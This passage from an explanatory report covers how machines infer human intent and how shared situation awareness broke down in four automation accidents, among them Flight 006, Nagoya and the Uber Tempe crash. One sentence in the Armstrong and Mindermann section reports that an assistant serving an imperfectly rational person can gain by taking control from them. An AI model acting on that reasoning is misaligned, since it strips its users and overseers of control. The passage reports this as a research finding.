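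The controllers rejected 25% of the replays of their own solutions, but these rejections were not necessarily contradictions. Controllers could move the other aircraft as they liked, so the traffic around the conflict may have been different when the replay appeared. Some may have seen their first solution turn out badly and learned from it. People also reject some advice whatever it is, and these controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, all of which were safe. The difference between 43% and 25% is a firmer finding. It shows that controllers had personal preferences, but that these preferences did not alone determine which solutions they accepted.

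The 25% figure is also less precise than it would be from 256 independent trials, which would give a 95% range of roughly 20% to 30%. The trials came from only 16 people at one centre, with an average of two and a half years' experience, so the real range is wider. The simulation ran at four times normal speed and did not let controllers change aircraft altitudes, which they commonly do to separate traffic at cruising height.

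### Bias, display or inconsistency

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They examined whether the Shannon controllers might have rejected their own solutions because they distrusted machines, had a poor display, or were inconsistent.

In the test for bias, researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so acceptance could hardly differ by source. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. There may well be a bias against machines, but this experiment could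 not show whether it affects decisions.

The nine trainees compared two displays, one of which showed more fully which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. They found the fuller display easier to understand but accepted advice at the same rate with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither display explained individual pieces of advice, and one that did might have had more effect.

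As a test of consistency, all 14 controllers solved the same conflict by hand four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft approached each other at right angles and at the same speed, so no solution was obviously best. Ten of the 14 controllers solved it the same way all four times. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because a controller had to meet only one of four definitions of "the same way": choosing the same aircraft each time, moving the same number of aircraft, always turning the first aircraft behind (or in front of) the other, or always ending up with the same aircraft ahead.

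It is possible to work out roughly how much consistency these definitions would find in people who had none. Suppose a controller tosses a coin to decide which aircraft to turn first, another to decide whether it goes in front or behind, and a third to decide whether to move one aircraft or both. The first two tosses together determine which aircraft ends up ahead. The chance of matching in all four repetitions on at least one definition is then

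1 − (42/64 × 7/8) ≈ 43%,

where 42/64 is the chance of failing on all three definitions that depend on the first two coins, and 7/8 is the chance of failing on the third coin. About six of the 14 would pass by luck, and ten or more would pass about 3% of the time. So the controllers were probably more consistent than coin-tossers, though not by a huge margin. Westin and colleagues also report that all 14 were consistent in at least three of the four repetitions, but about 96% of coin-tossers would meet that standard.

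Under a stricter definition of consistency, however, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) found that only three of the same 14 controllers turned the same aircraft in the same direction at least three times out of four, and only one did so all four times.

The Shannon controllers had varied in the same way. In one of their conflicts, Westin counted 20 different solutions in 64 attempts, yet 15 of the 16 controllers consistently ended up with the same aircraft ahead. They seem to have cared much more about the final arrangement of the traffic than about how they reached it. But the replayed advice specified which aircraft to turn and in which direction, and controllers varied those details from one attempt to the next. This makes inconsistency the best supported of the three explanations. A direct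 test would be to check whether the controllers who varied most also rejected their own solutions most often.

Controllers had some idea of how consistent they were, as their self-ratings correlated moderately with one of the four measures of consistency (a rank correlation of 0.49, only just significant with 14 people). They were less informative about their solutions, often saying that the one they chose was "obvious" or "makes sense". When researchers showed them a still picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it, four said they would turn the first aircraft behind the second. Nobody said they would turn the second behind the first, although they had done that 34% of the time. A machine that learned from these answers would have missed one of their favourite solutions. Learning from recordings, as in a later trial of machine learning with controllers, would have captured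 it, but the machine would still have had to work out whether they cared which aircraft turned.

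## What a machine can infer about a person from behaviour

A machine that learns from recordings of people at work has to reason backwards from what they did to what they were trying to do. The standard method is Bayesian goal inference. The machine starts with a list of goals the person might have and a prior for each, which is its probability before the person does anything informative. When the person acts, the machine multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

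P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The likelihoods have to come from a theory of how people choose. The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) writes it as

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

where Q measures how well the action serves the goal and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. If β is 2, the person takes an action that is better by one unit about 7.4 times as often as the alternative. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes it as a widely used choice that can account for errors as long as they are not systematic.

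### A pilot pushes the nose down

Suppose a cockpit system considers three explanations for a pilot's behaviour. The pilot may be landing with a clear head, going around, or disoriented. The pilot then pushes the nose down. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation is:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of nose down | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing with a clear head | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.420 | 0.771 |
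| Going around | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Disoriented | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.220 |

Lowering the nose nearly rules out a go-around, which would require a climb. But landing is still 3.5 times as likely as disorientation, as it was before the pilot moved. The probability of disorientation has risen slightly because a go-around is now much less likely. Watching the pilot hold the nose down for another ten seconds would not help distinguish landing from disorientation if both explanations predict it equally well. The system's judgement of whether the pilot is fit to fly therefore depends entirely on the priors its designers chose. Autoland had the same problem interpreting the King Air crew's lack of control inputs.

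The three explanations also differ in kind. Landing and going around are goals, while disorientation is a state in which a pilot may have the same goal as a clear-headed one but pursue it badly.

### Separating what people want from how badly they pursue it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine cannot work out from behaviour alone what a person wants and how they act on it. The paper models a person as a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The result holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

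Call the planner *p* and the reward function *R*, so that the person's behaviour is *p*(*R*). Now define a reversed planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. If we give the reversed planner the reversed reward function, the two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

In a cockpit, *p* and *R* might describe a competent pilot who wants to land safely. The reversed pair describes a pilot who wants to crash but is so consistently wrong about how to do it that every flight ends in a safe landing. Both pilots would fly in exactly the same way, so a machine could not tell them apart from recordings of their flights.

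Most people would dismiss the second pilot as absurd, perhaps because the first explanation seems simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that reply using a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length. Some silly explanations are even close to the shortest possible:

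| What the pilot wants | How the pilot chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Does what the pilot does, whatever the goal |
| To do exactly what the pilot does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what the pilot does at each moment | As badly as possible |

A sensible explanation is probably longer than these because it has to include the details of human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

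Their poker example is less far-fetched than the suicidal pilot. Alice calls with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he does. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Seeing how she reached the decision could show which goal she has, but for a human player that would require knowing what her brain activity represents.

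The theorem still allows a machine to predict people. The competent pilot and the would-be crasher fly identically, so a system that only needs to keep other traffic out of the way could use either explanation. The choice of explanation matters when the machine helps or overrules the person. If a pilot regularly descends early, she may prefer a long, shallow approach, or she may misjudge her height. A machine that mistakes misjudgement for preference will help her repeat a dangerous error, while the opposite mistake will lead it to keep correcting a sound technique. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine built to satisfy the preferences of an imperfectly rational person can gain by taking control from them, a conflict that the off-switch game models.

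Even if people choose perfectly, many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Watching people in more situations solves this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a machine that observes them in sufficiently different environments can apply what it has learned to new ones. More observation would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's machine, which already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation and still cannot choose between the explanations.

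### Adding assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the machine "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but it treats errors as random slips. If a pilot always raises the nose too late before touchdown, a machine using this assumption would eventually infer that she likes firm landings. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. A dead end followed by backtracking can then be evidence of the person's goal. The paper's method outperformed standard ones at inferring goals from both successful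 and failed attempts. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes further by separating mistaken goals and plans from mistaken actions, the only kind of mistake that Boltzmann rationality covers. In aviation, a mistaken goal might be lining up with the wrong runway, a mistaken plan might be choosing a route that uses too much fuel, and a mistaken action might be pulling the wrong lever.

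These assumptions work well if they are true of the person. Checking them from behaviour is much harder, as Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved for a simple case. Someone repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes succeed, and learns from the results as he perceives them. A biased person registers a real success as a success with probability *u*, and a real failure as a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

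ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.2, an option that works half the time will seem to the person to work 60% of the time. They will make the same choices as an unbiased person for whom it does work 60% of the time. A machine that observes only choices cannot tell the two people apart, however long it observes them.

This is a bit less discouraging for safety-critical teams than it sounds, because an aircraft's computer often records the results of a pilot's choices, which the machine in the proof cannot observe. If the computer has data on how many of her late approaches were unstable, it has some basis for judging whether her confidence in them is justified.

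### Asking, testing and combining evidence

The machine can also ask the person questions. Suppose the cockpit system asks the pilot for the current altitude, and that a clear-headed pilot answers correctly 95% of the time and a disoriented one 30% of the time. A correct answer raises the odds that the pilot is clear-headed from 3.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, while failure to answer correctly makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of disorientation. Either result is stronger evidence than the system could get from any amount of watching the aircraft's nose. The numbers would need adjusting if, as on the King Air, the pilot might be talking on another frequency. A question about altitude also works better than one about why the pilot did something, because people answer the second kind much less reliably.

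Biechy and colleagues examined a more intrusive test, in which the machine makes the person's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. They proved that a finite number of failures is enough to tell the two apart if the starting belief is confident enough. The test can fail when the bias is fixed, because a person who misses some successes but registers every failure correctly (*v* = 0) sees a run of failures just as an unbiased person does. An instructor could run the test in a simulator, but it should not be used on a pilot in flight.

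People can't always tell a machine that their plans have changed. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bricklayer who moves indoors when it rains and can't tell the robot because of the noise and ear protection. The paper tests a robot that works with a person in a kitchen with 30 possible recipes. The robot chooses jobs that would help with many of the recipes still possible, such as chopping vegetables that could go into a salad or a stew. Since neither partner repeats a job, the person is left with the more distinctive ones, which reveal the recipe. When the person's actions no longer fit any single recipe, the robot infers a change of mind and works out which earlier actions still matter. It identified new goals faster than three other methods. But the robot had a complete list of goals, could see every action and took turns with its partner,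 and none of these conditions would hold with a flight crew in an emergency.

Researchers are also trying to combine several kinds of evidence. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue platform that records the operator's actions, the mission context and the vehicles' movements, though its Bayesian model of intent is still under development. In a small pilot study, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gave a language model four possible goals for its human partner, all equally likely at first. The average probability of the true goal rose with each update, and the version that inferred goals needed the fewest steps to finish the task.

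Signals from the body might seem a way around the problem, but *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that they are noisy and vary both between people and within the same person. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), which uses such signals, still calls the combination of different evidence to anticipate intent an open question. Extra evidence also has to distinguish the right explanations. A racing heart, for example, fits a clear-headed pilot in an emergency about as well as a confused one. (Sensors for attention and fatigue have the same limitation.)

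### How well current models infer beliefs and intent

Language models learn many assumptions about people from what people have written. This makes them promising for interpreting behaviour, since a designer doesn't have to list every possible goal and error. Testing them is hard because somebody has to know what the person was really thinking.

In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) put 50 participants into pairs. One, the Guide, had a map with a route on it, and the other, the Follower, had to draw the route from typed instructions. Afterwards the participants went through their 2,987 actions and labelled what they had been doing, whether they thought their partner had understood, and how clear the team's goal was. Models then predicted the labels for a participant's next turn.

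| | Followers | Guides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner had understood | 70–76% | 36–51% |
| Reason for the participant's own action | 55–60% | 27–32% |

These are the ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the test sessions, participants labelled their partner as having understood about 65% of the time and their own action as carrying out an agreed plan about 42% of the time, so a program that always gave those two answers would do about as well overall. This comparison is rough, because Guides and Followers may have used the labels differently. The models also had the participant's earlier labels, which a machine in a control room would not have. A much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained on the data did better with Followers, at 84% and 65–70%, but no better with Guides.

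The Guide is the more worrying case for a safety-critical team. Guides did most of their planning and checking in their heads and could only send messages, much like a supervisor who watches an automated system and occasionally speaks. The labels are self-reports, collected mostly after the event, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect participants' mistakes about their own reasons.

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, avoided self-reports by using simulated partners whose beliefs followed from what they had seen and heard. In one task, five agents with private calendars had to arrange meetings. Claude Opus 5.5 identified every agent's beliefs correctly, but when asked for the best plan given what one agent knew, it produced one in only 67.9% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in every case. A model can therefore identify its partner's beliefs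 correctly and still fail to use them in planning.

A model can also complete a task while misjudging what people believe. In a household task, Claude correctly inferred 71% of the agents' beliefs about where things were, against 95% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% for Gemini, yet all three completed between 92% and 95% of the tasks. Many decisions depended on only one or two beliefs. Claude did worst with agents who had learned nothing new, misjudging 36% of their beliefs but only 8% of the beliefs that new information had changed. An operator who missed an update has also learned nothing new, and a machine teammate that overlooks this will have no reason to pass the update on.

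Earlier models tended to attribute too much to people. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) had three models and a pair of human annotators track the beliefs and goals of two-person search teams from transcripts of six conversations. They compared the results with annotations that drew on video. The human annotators added 233 beliefs and goals that the video-based record did not support, while the models added between 446 and 1,510. But the humans made many other errors, and language models judged the comparison. The researchers checked only one conversation by hand, and found that the judge was right about only 52% of the errors it attributed to the humans.

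Training a model to do better on tests of this kind may not make it a better partner. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took techniques that raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on stories about what characters believe, and tried them on problems that a model solves with a simulated user. The change in overall accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.76 percentage points to a gain of 0.25. The techniques did make GPT-4o better at emotional support. Both models are old, but Yin and colleagues found that much newer models have a similar gap between inferring beliefs and using them.

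### People who adapt to the machine

All these methods estimate how people with a given goal tend to act. Once people know that a machine is watching or helping them, they may act differently, and the estimates go out of date. For example, a pilot who finds the King Air's 20-minute inactivity advisory annoying might learn to turn a knob every 15 minutes. The movement would then be evidence of a habit, which a drowsy pilot could keep up for some time.

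The machine's help can also hide evidence that its model of a person is wrong. In *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026), people reached for a target while holding a robot that made their movements faster and more accurate. The robot predicted how long each reach would take and updated its model when the person finished early or late. But it also held them quite stiffly to the planned movement, so they had to work against it to finish earlier or later than predicted. Someone who didn't make that effort would have appeared to confirm the prediction. Advice can have the same effect. Some of Westin's controllers accepted suggestions they disagreed with, and a system that learned from those acceptances would have recorded them as preferences.

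People also change because they are still learning the job. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that most earlier work assumes fixed human behaviour. They studied a learner whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. A machine can do nearly as well as such a learner by assuming that the last action taken was the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the alternatives. The machine might identify a pilot's favourite runway but be unable to predict which one she would want if it closed. Under the stronger assumption that people's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the machine can recover those values by counting how often people choose each action.

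Those guarantees apply to a person learning about a world whose rules stay the same. If the machine is also updating its model of the person, each is trying to predict something that changes in response to its predictions. Two people in this position often settle on shared conventions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired participants with either another person or GPT-5 for 50 rounds of a communication game, without telling them which, and found that people and models did not form conventions with each other. If developers stop the machine from learning in service, its model of the operators will become less accurate as they get used to it.

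## How shared situation awareness breaks down

A person and a machine can work well together even if each lacks some information, as long as neither needs what it lacks. The King Air's pilots never had to take over from Autoland, so the gaps in their knowledge of it did no harm. In each of the four accidents below, the people or the machine needed information they didn't have. Official investigators established, often to the second, what information each had. It is less certain which extra fact would have prevented each accident, but every case has a strong candidate.

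### An autopilot that hid a growing problem

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped producing thrust. The two left engines then produced more thrust than the one still working on the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

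A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and as the aircraft slowed down it had to turn the wheel further. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) (the NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board) gives these values from the flight recorder:

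| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:40 | 7° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then returning to centre | 64° right |

For the first minute, the aircraft's bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up nearly all its ability to control it. The captain knew about the engine and was watching the airspeed fall. The only other sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse was the position of the control wheel in front of him. Pilots do not routinely look at the wheel's position, and his hands were not on it.

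The attitude indicator, which displays bank and pitch, showed the roll once the autopilot reached its limit, but by then the captain was concentrating on the airspeed indicator beside it. When he disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already banked at 64°. It rolled all the way over and fell into cloud. The crew thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB found that the instruments were probably working and the pilots were probably disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he could see the horizon. Large parts of the tail had torn off, and two people were seriously injured.

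The missing information was how close the autopilot was to its limit. An alert at the limit would have sounded while the wings were still nearly level, 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. He would probably have had time to use the rudder.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual had recommended trimming the rudder and disengaging the autopilot after an engine failure. The board also considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taiwan, but found that his performance did not support that explanation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) lists the accident among cases in which automation reached its limits without warning the crew or without the crew noticing. The two accounts are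 compatible, but the board's suggests training captains to watch their instruments, while Billings's suggests showing them how much correction the autopilot is applying.

### A crew and an autopilot with opposite goals

In the Nagoya accident of 26 April 1994, the pilots knew which mode the automation was in and still lost control. China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R carrying 271 people, was approaching the airport at night with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the GO lever, which commands a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, covers the next 100 seconds:

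| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Someone in the crew engages both autopilots, with go-around mode still active |
| 13 to 31 | The first officer pushes the nose down while the autopilots move the stabiliser almost fully nose-up |
| 52 | A stall-protection function adds thrust, which pushes the nose up |
| 57 | The captain takes the controls at about 510 feet |
| 66 | Thrust increases again and the aircraft starts to climb steeply |
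| 86 | The aircraft stops climbing at about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing 264 people |

The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are hinged surfaces along its rear edge. The first officer's control wheel moved the elevators, while the autopilots could move the whole stabiliser. When he pushed the wheel to get back down to the normal approach path, the autopilots, which were set to climb, moved the stabiliser to cancel the effect. Disconnecting the autopilots did not solve the problem, because the stabiliser stayed where they had left it.

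The autopilots had accurate information about the aircraft's path and the selected mode, but they could not represent the crew's intention to land. The captain knew about the mode and warned the first officer about it twice. But the pilots failed to change it and did not realise that the stabiliser was moving. Its position indicators were on the central pedestal, outside their normal field of view in a dark cockpit. The first officer felt strong resistance in the wheel but did not tell the captain.

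Human factors researchers call this an automation surprise, meaning that the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Better mode labels might not have helped much, since the crew could read the label but did not know what pushing against that mode would do. They needed to know that the stabiliser was moving against them. Airbus had originally designed an audible warning for this, but removed it from autopilot flight entirely after the British regulator complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for a reduction. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought a continuous warning would have made the crew recognise the change or suspect a fault.

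The commission listed 12 causal factors, including the design of the GO lever, poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's delay in taking over and unclear manuals. Three similar incidents had occurred, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. Airbus had since developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines had put off installing it until the computers needed repair.

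That modification would probably have prevented the accident even if the crew had learned nothing about the stabiliser. It makes the software treat a hard push as evidence that the pilot disagrees, whereas the version on Flight 140 treated the push as a disturbance to correct. Either telling the pilots about the stabiliser or giving the autopilot some indication of what the pilots wanted could therefore have closed the gap in understanding.

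### A test car and a driver who both missed a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB's report allows a comparison of the software's record with the video of her gaze:

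| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", finds her in the car's path and delays braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
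| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control until she steers | Turns the wheel |

The software located the pedestrian early enough but failed to predict where she would go, because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. It assumed that an object newly classified as "other" was stationary and that a "bicycle" would travel along its lane. As a result, it never used her successive positions, which led across the road, to predict that she would cross. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

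The operator lacked the information that the software had, namely that something was on the road ahead. But she could have identified a person with a bicycle far more easily than the software could. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. The software had no such information about her, either. A camera recorded her face, but Uber used the recordings only for checks afterwards, and rarely did those. (Monitoring a driver's attention as it happens is a different use of the same camera.)

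The software needed the pedestrian's track, which it had measured but discarded when it reclassified her. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At 44 mph (about 20 metres a second), the car therefore needed about 41 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It had been detecting her for 3.5 seconds by then, but it did not recognise the emergency for almost another second.

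Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the system did not alert her. If the software then calculated that its maximum braking could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was controlling the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also criticised Uber for its safety culture and for removing a second operator from the cars, and Arizona for its lack of oversight. It noted that the pedestrian had crossed unlawfully and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

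### A wrong classification that the crew could not check

In Kuwait in March 2003, a US Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, tracked a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The system misclassified the jet and, unlike in Tempe, the classification stayed the same. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

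The Patriot computer had data on the aircraft's flight path and its failure to reply to an identification query. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base could meet them. The Patriot crew had very little with which to check the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

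The Tornado's crew did not know that the battery could not identify them. The British inquiry concluded that their transponder, the device that answers identification queries, had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, and the crew could use the procedure for flying with a dead transponder only if they knew theirs was dead. The inquiry found that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the firing. The Tornado's crew could therefore have prevented the firing if they had received a warning about their transponder, and the battery's crew could have done so if they had received a report of a friendly aircraft on that route.

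The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it looked. If, hypothetically, 2,000 friendly aircraft flew past a battery for every hostile missile, and one in 1,000 of those aircraft had a dead transponder, there would be two silent friendly aircraft for every silent missile. A flight path like a missile's raises the odds that the object is a missile, but raises them less when the criteria for a match are very broad.

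The American and British investigators disagreed more about emphasis than about facts. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports the American finding that the crew followed its procedures and was not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with a doctrine of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Its investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

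Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the campaign, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people by the U.S. Army's count. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery, without killing anyone. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, attribute the Patriot shootings to misclassified tracks and warn that people who supervise automation tend to lose both situation awareness and skill. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles over 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

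SpaceNews reports that a Defense Science Board task force thought the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. For the Tornado, at least, that is only part of the answer, because a human crew decided to fire and had about a minute to decide otherwise. Giving the crew more authority would have achieved little without evidence from outside the Patriot's own radar and computer.

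The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, may raise the same question about evidence, but its causes remain disputed. Without an official timeline like those for the four accidents, it is impossible to tell what the people involved knew, what any software showed them, or whether both were wrong in the same way.

### Why late handovers fail

A machine and its supervisor each repeat a loop of observing, deciding and acting, but at very different speeds. An autopilot corrects an aircraft continuously, while a captain looks from one instrument to the next and talks to the crew. A handover from the fast loop to the slow one works only if

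time remaining > time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the vehicle to respond

In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which left far too little time to respond. Even the silent one-second delay was far too short for someone who had not been watching. The Irish air traffic controllers in Westin's experiment were already looking at the screen, and they still took about five seconds on average just to accept or reject a suggestion.

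More time would not have been enough on the two airliners, because both captains took control without knowing what the automation had done to the aircraft. The captain at Nagoya did so 43 seconds before the crash, and Flight 006's captain had more than three minutes between the engine trouble and the loss of control. At Nagoya, the stabiliser was almost fully nose-up. The captain first tried to continue the landing and then chose to go around. Going around would have been reasonable if the stabiliser had been where he thought it was, but the added thrust raised the nose further.

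A fast control loop also tends to hand over at a bad moment. While it can still compensate, the aircraft looks steady, and the pilot sees the deterioration only once the loop can no longer compensate. On Flight 006, the bank barely changed in the 61 seconds between the engine's final failure and the autopilot reaching its limit. The aircraft then rolled through 67° in the next 67 seconds, rolling fastest at the end, just as the captain took over. The NTSB observed that a pilot who switches from monitoring to controlling needs time to assess the situation, and that the aircraft's departure from stable flight may get worse during that time.

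An earlier handover would help with this, but if the 747's autopilot had sounded an alert whenever the wheel was 7° off centre, crews would have heard it often and might have learned to ignore it or asked Boeing to remove it. Airbus's stabiliser warning was removed after a complaint of that kind. A useful threshold depends on both the size of the remaining margin and how quickly it is shrinking. Between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, the wheel moved about 13°. At that rate, the last 3° would have taken about seven seconds, though they actually took 33. An alert based on the rate would have come somewhat early, which seems much better than coming late.

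Some loops, such as planning, run much more slowly than any crew's. Planners had published the routes and heights for aircraft returning to the Tornado's base without taking account of the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Tornado's crew followed those procedures correctly. A handover in the last minute could not easily have repaired the planners' mistake, which neither crew knew about.

### Measuring what a team shares

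To find gaps in shared situation awareness before they contribute to an accident, researchers use a simulator and Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. They stop the simulation without warning, blank the displays, and ask participants questions at all three levels of situation awareness: perception (how fast is the aircraft flying?), comprehension (why is the autopilot turning the wheel?), and projection (what will happen if the speed falls further?). They then compare the answers with the simulator's record and resume the exercise.

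To measure what a team shares, researchers put the same questions to each member and count the items that everyone gets right. Suppose there are ten items that a person and a machine both need to know. The person has eight right and the machine seven, and six of these are the same:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
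| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Their shared situation awareness is 60% (6 of 10 items), although their average individual score is 75%. At least one of them is right about nine items, so perfect communication could raise the shared score to 90% if they believed whichever of them was right. Neither is right about the tenth item, for which they would need a new source of information, such as another sensor or a call to headquarters.

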